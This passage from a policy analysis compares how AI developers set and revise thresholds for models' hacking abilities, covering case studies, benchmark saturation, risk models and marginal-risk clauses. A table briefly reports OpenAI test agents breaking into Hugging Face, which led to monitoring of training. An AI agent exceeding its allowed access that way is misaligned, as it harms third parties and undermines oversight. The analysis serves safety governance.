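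A public minimum seems better than either a secret threshold or complete freedom for developers. A law could describe in words, much as OpenAI's High and Critical levels do, the hacking ability at which every large developer must have safeguards. Independent assessors could then choose and replace the tests without new legislation, and keep individual tasks secret where necessary. Developers could still set stricter thresholds. The minimum would also have to cover open-weight models before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

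## What the cases share and where they differ

The cases differ in what people measured and in which rule, if any, applied to the result.

| Case | Decisive evidence | Threshold wording | Decision | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | Hard challenges solved rose from 6 to 11 of 12, but no complete attacks | High-impact attacks ten times cheaper; from September 2025, additional harm "at severe scale" | Below the CCL, released with safeguards | Harder tests, and a new definition that Google did not tie to the results |
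| Extortion and espionage campaigns using Claude, 2025 | Claude did much of the hands-on work in real intrusions | None for hacking | Anthropic shared information with authorities and partners | Better detection of misuse |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | More than 500 real flaws, very few working exploits | None for hacking | General release with monitoring | A statement that better exploitation would call for more safeguards |
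| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Passed all three of OpenAI's tests | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Treated as High, released with safeguards | OpenAI retired two of the tests by September |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Working exploits for zero-days in major software | None in the scaling policy | Vetted partners only | Public and restricted versions of later models |
| OpenAI's test agents, July 2026 | Break-in at Hugging Face | High, with disputed rules for internal use | OpenAI paused some training | Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools |
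| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Zero-day exploits for a browser and an operating system | Critical: zero-days in "many" hardened critical systems | Rated Critical, released with restricted access | A promised new framework, still unpublished in early December |

Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold in any of the three cases that involved its models. In the other four cases, Google or OpenAI had written a threshold in advance but still had to decide what it meant.

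### From scores to access limits

Developers relied on tests that their models outgrew within months. OpenAI dropped two of the tests behind its High rating, Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of Google's hard challenges, and Anthropic's models reached 100% on Cybench. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows the same pattern at a company that was behind the leaders. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9% on Cybench, up from 65.4% for the version Meta had released three months earlier. Yet it solved only 0.8% of tasks in ExploitGym and 0.5% in CyScenarioBench, both newer tests.

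Saturation partly follows from how people choose tests. A test is informative when current models solve some of its tasks, but the next models are then likely to solve the rest. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that tests of safeguards may stay useful for longer, because they measure how well the protections hold up rather than how skilled the model is. Developers would still have to repeat them, since attackers keep finding new ways around the protections.

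A company can rate a model on low scores alone, but it usually discusses high scores before deciding. Under its framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group can clear a model without further work if it scores below them. If the model scores above them, the group weighs all the evidence and can order a deeper investigation.

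Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* relies more on published numbers. Meta gives a model ten attempts at each challenge in a set of simple capture-the-flag exercises. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk "high" and does not deploy it until harder tests are finished. Otherwise the risk is rated "moderate or lower". If all the challenges were equally difficult, a model with a 13% chance of success per attempt would solve about 75% of them, so the threshold is easy to reach, which is appropriate for an early warning. The harder tests require more judgement. For example, Meta's staff have to decide whether a flaw is "critical" and whether the software it affects is "popular".

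Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 was "high" for hacking, but released it with safeguards that it judged to have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". OpenAI had reasoned in the same way about GPT-5.3-Codex, and at first about Astra. Meta's report is inconsistent about the strength of its evidence. Meta wrote in one passage that it could not rule the ability out, and in another that the model had "demonstrated" it.

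Developers can accept a High rating on weak evidence because it now leads to filters and identity checks, and they can still sell the model. If the rating banned a release, a company would have good reason to demand proof first. Astra was the exception, since the mere suspicion of a Critical rating delayed training. Such precaution is better than waiting for certainty, but it protects people only as well as the filters and identity checks work.

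### Capability, uplift and outcome

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report compares several kinds of threshold. A risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of a given loss, addresses the danger directly but is difficult to apply. A capability threshold is easier to test and is the most common kind. An outcome threshold is defined by how much the model would contribute to a particular harmful event. Applying it requires realistic scenarios, which are hard to write.

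The Forum also collected its members' wording as of January 2026, and its table shows how loosely people use the word "threshold". The table includes Anthropic's entry on "Cyber Operations", for which the company had set no required safeguards. Anthropic deleted the entry eleven days after the Forum published the report.

The Forum classes uplift thresholds as capability thresholds, but they also require someone to choose what to compare the model with. Amazon counts help to a moderately skilled attacker "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so its baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a better hacking tool. Google compares the model with a world that has no generative AI, so its baseline stays fixed.

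Meta is the only member whose levels the Forum classes as outcomes. Meta (2025) originally listed three:

- **Cyber 1:** automated compromise of a whole corporate network that follows best security practice.
- **Cyber 2:** automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them.
- **Cyber 3:** widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams carried out at scale.

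Only the third outcome describes harm to people. The first two describe what a model can do to a computer system, so in practice they were demanding capability thresholds. The commentary *Meta Frontier AI Framework* called the bar for the cyber outcomes "very high".

Meta rewrote all three cyber thresholds in April 2026. Cyber 1 now covers an attack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", even if the victim has only the security typical of similar organisations. Cyber 2 no longer requires the software to follow best practice, but it now also requires casualties or losses on that scale. Meta gives no figure for a significant loss.

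A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model breaks into reasonably well-defended company networks by itself in 90% of attempts. Criminals succeed in 85% of attempts with an open-weight model and 10% without AI, and the average victim loses $200,000.

| Kind of threshold | What counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, as in OpenAI's High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Reached |
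| Uplift over existing tools, as in Amazon's baseline | 90% compared with 85% | Probably not reached |
| Uplift over a world without generative AI, as in Google's baseline | 90% compared with 10% | Large uplift, but Google also requires severe harm |
| Outcome of a single attack | $200,000 | Not reached |
| Outcome of 10,000 successful attacks | $2 billion | Probably reached |

The last two rows differ only in whether losses are added up across incidents. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that most frameworks are written with single disasters in mind. Cybercrime, however, does its damage through many smaller incidents. California's SB 53 also leaves out this cumulative damage because it counts deaths and losses within a single incident.

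A capability threshold is the best of the three for deciding when a developer must have safeguards, because the result doesn't change when a rival releases a similar model or when the first victims are small. It is a poor guide to how strong the safeguards should be, because deciding that requires an estimate of the harm, which depends on facts about attackers that testing the model can't reveal.

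### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Some researchers want to make that estimate explicit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the organisation SaferAI, contains nine risk models, which cover different kinds of attack. Each divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers then use an AI model's benchmark scores to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do.

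These estimates are uncertain, so the researchers combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a plausible value for each input and calculates the resulting loss. This produces a range of possible losses and their probabilities. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* explains that the results can be used to estimate the probability that annual damage will exceed a certain sum. A developer or government could set a limit in the same terms.

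In its simplest form, expected damage per year is *N* × *A* × *P* × *H*, where *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the average damage per success. The numbers below are invented.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Total with AI if this input had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | $1.92 billion |
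| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 400 | $360 million |
| Chance of success | 4% | 6% | $1.92 billion |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $400,000 | $3.6 billion |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$200 million** | **$2.88 billion** | |

Damage rises about fourteenfold, mostly because each attacker makes eight times as many attempts. If attempts per attacker had stayed at 50, damage would have less than doubled. Average damage per success falls in this example because cheap attacks make smaller victims worth attacking.

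Most hacking tests measure something close to the third input, the chance of success, which contributes only a factor of 1.5 here. The cost and speed of an attack are better indicators of the number of attempts, but developers report them less consistently. The cheap, persistent attacks that the British authorities described in autumn 2026 are consistent with the number of attempts mattering more than the chance of success.

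The input that drives the increase may not cause most of the uncertainty. Suppose the researchers are fairly sure that the number of attempts is between 200 and 800, which puts the total between $1.44 billion and $5.76 billion. If average damage could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million, because a few attacks might be disastrous, the total could range from $720 million to $72 billion. A government that set its limit at $5 billion could not tell whether this model was above it.

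Simple multiplication also treats the inputs as independent, but many more attempts would lead companies to improve their defences, which would lower the chance of success. The formula suits worms especially badly because a worm spreads by itself, so one release can hit thousands of victims. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* therefore models them separately, using data-destroying worms such as NotPetya as examples. GovAI notes that few published risk models explain how AI hacking ability might lead to harm.

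The weakest part is the inference from test scores to real attacks. SaferAI's method began with just two cybersecurity benchmarks, which *Quantitative AI risk assessment* calls "probably the main limitation". Some experts objected that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to estimate. The researchers are working on adding evidence from cyber ranges and transcripts of what models did.

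Such risk models are still too uncertain to replace capability thresholds, but developers could publish one alongside each rating. When a company says only that an AI model does not add "severe" harm, outsiders have little to dispute. If the company also published its assumptions, such as attackers making 50 attempts a year, people who investigate real attacks could show if that number was wrong.

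### When a rival has already released a similar model

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a world in which other models already exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause that lets the company lower its required safeguards on these grounds. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must then meet three conditions:

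- It judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can already download an equally capable model, blocking the same requests in a closed model mainly hinders defenders. The clause also requires more openness than Google's, which only lets the company consider rival models when deciding on a release.

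But the conditions allow safeguards to weaken gradually. The third lets OpenAI lower its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer. The first does not prevent small increases in risk from adding up. If five developers in turn each raised the total risk by 10%, considering that too little to matter, the risk would end up 61% higher. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework doesn't require a public acknowledgement. There is no sign that OpenAI has formally used the clause for a hacking rating.

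Open-weight models make the third condition almost meaningless. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so nearly any safeguard on a closed model is more protective. That leaves OpenAI's first condition as the only meaningful constraint, and it depends on how close the open model is to the closed one.

Moonshot tried a safeguard that remains after users download the model. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). In February, the Frontier Model Forum had described methods that limit a model's abilities this way as largely experimental and not widely used against hacking.

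The removal had a limited effect. The model failed twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Much of hacking is programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Someone with suitable data could also train the missing knowledge back in. Unlike trusted access, the removal weakens the model for defenders as much as for attackers.

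The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a poor reason for OpenAI to relax its safeguards. One test score does not establish that a model is High, let alone Critical, so the release gives OpenAI almost no basis for deciding how to protect Astra. Moonshot also took a precaution by leaving data out of training, and OpenAI's framework does not explain how to compare that with filters and identity checks. The case for using the clause would be much stronger if another developer published an equally capable model without any such precaution.

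### Have developers moved their thresholds?

Critics suspect that developers rewrite a threshold when a model is about to reach it. Developers can reply that the early thresholds were guesses, made before anyone had seen a model with such abilities, and that a responsible company corrects its guesses. OpenAI called its 2023 levels "speculative".

If companies were avoiding their own rules, they would revise them when a model was near a threshold, make the threshold harder to reach or weaken the requirements it triggers, and give no specific explanation. If they were correcting mistakes, they would cite evidence for the revisions and sometimes make the rules stricter.

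| Revision | Reaching the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical became possible to reach | OpenAI dropped the maximum score after safeguards |
| Google, February and September 2025 | Unclear overall, and the autonomy level disappeared | Google weakened its promise to pause, then removed it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Hacking disappeared from the policy | Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause |
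| Meta, April 2026 | Easier in most respects, but some levels now require large-scale harm | "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" |

All four companies loosened what they had promised to do once a model reached a threshold, so the last column supports one version of the charge. The middle column doesn't support the simpler version, because OpenAI and Meta made their thresholds easier to reach in important ways.

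OpenAI's new wording is the clearest correction, because it made the Critical level possible to reach and was adopted more than a year before the company had a model at that level. Dropping the maximum score is harder to defend as a correction. OpenAI gave a reason, but it replaced a limit outsiders could check with its own judgement of whether safeguards were sufficient. Its later reading of "halt further development" as a partial pause fits the critics' account better, because OpenAI chose that reading when it had a Critical model to develop.

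Google's revision fits neither account well. The timing and the missing explanations support the critics, but Google had no immediate need for a new threshold because it had found that its models were below the old one. If Google had been correcting its definitions in response to evidence, it would probably have restored the autonomy level after Anthropic reported largely automated intrusions in November 2025. Version 3.1, released five months later, did not include that level.

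Anthropic's removal of the hacking entry from its framework looks worst in its timing, because it took effect on the day staff first got access to an early version of Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had little to gain by removing the entry to accommodate the model, since the entry had required very little and Anthropic restricted the model anyway.

Meta's case is mixed. Its 2025 standard for the top level was that a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which becomes almost impossible to meet once several companies sell similar models. The definition was in effect a marginal-risk clause. Meta replaced it as the main standard with "substantially contribute", which is easier to meet, and added numerical tests that it had considered premature a year earlier. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the result "more rigorous", which is fair as a description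 of the tests.

It describes the consequences less fairly. Meta dated the new framework 7 April and presented it the next day together with its safety report on the first Muse Spark. Before safeguards, that model was at "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons. Meta's 2025 label for that level was "Do not release", and the new one is "Deploy with mitigations". The change was smaller than the labels suggest, because the old framework also required staff to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate levels, and it allowed development of a critical model to resume once they had found adequate safeguards. Meta also gave both labels in its list of key changes, which omits the rewritten cyber levels. Still, the company softened the label just as it had a model to release at that level.

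Developers could make the charge much easier to test by rating the next model after each revision under both the old and the new text, and publishing both ratings. If the ratings differed, outsiders would know what the revision had changed, and the company would have to explain why the new rating was better.
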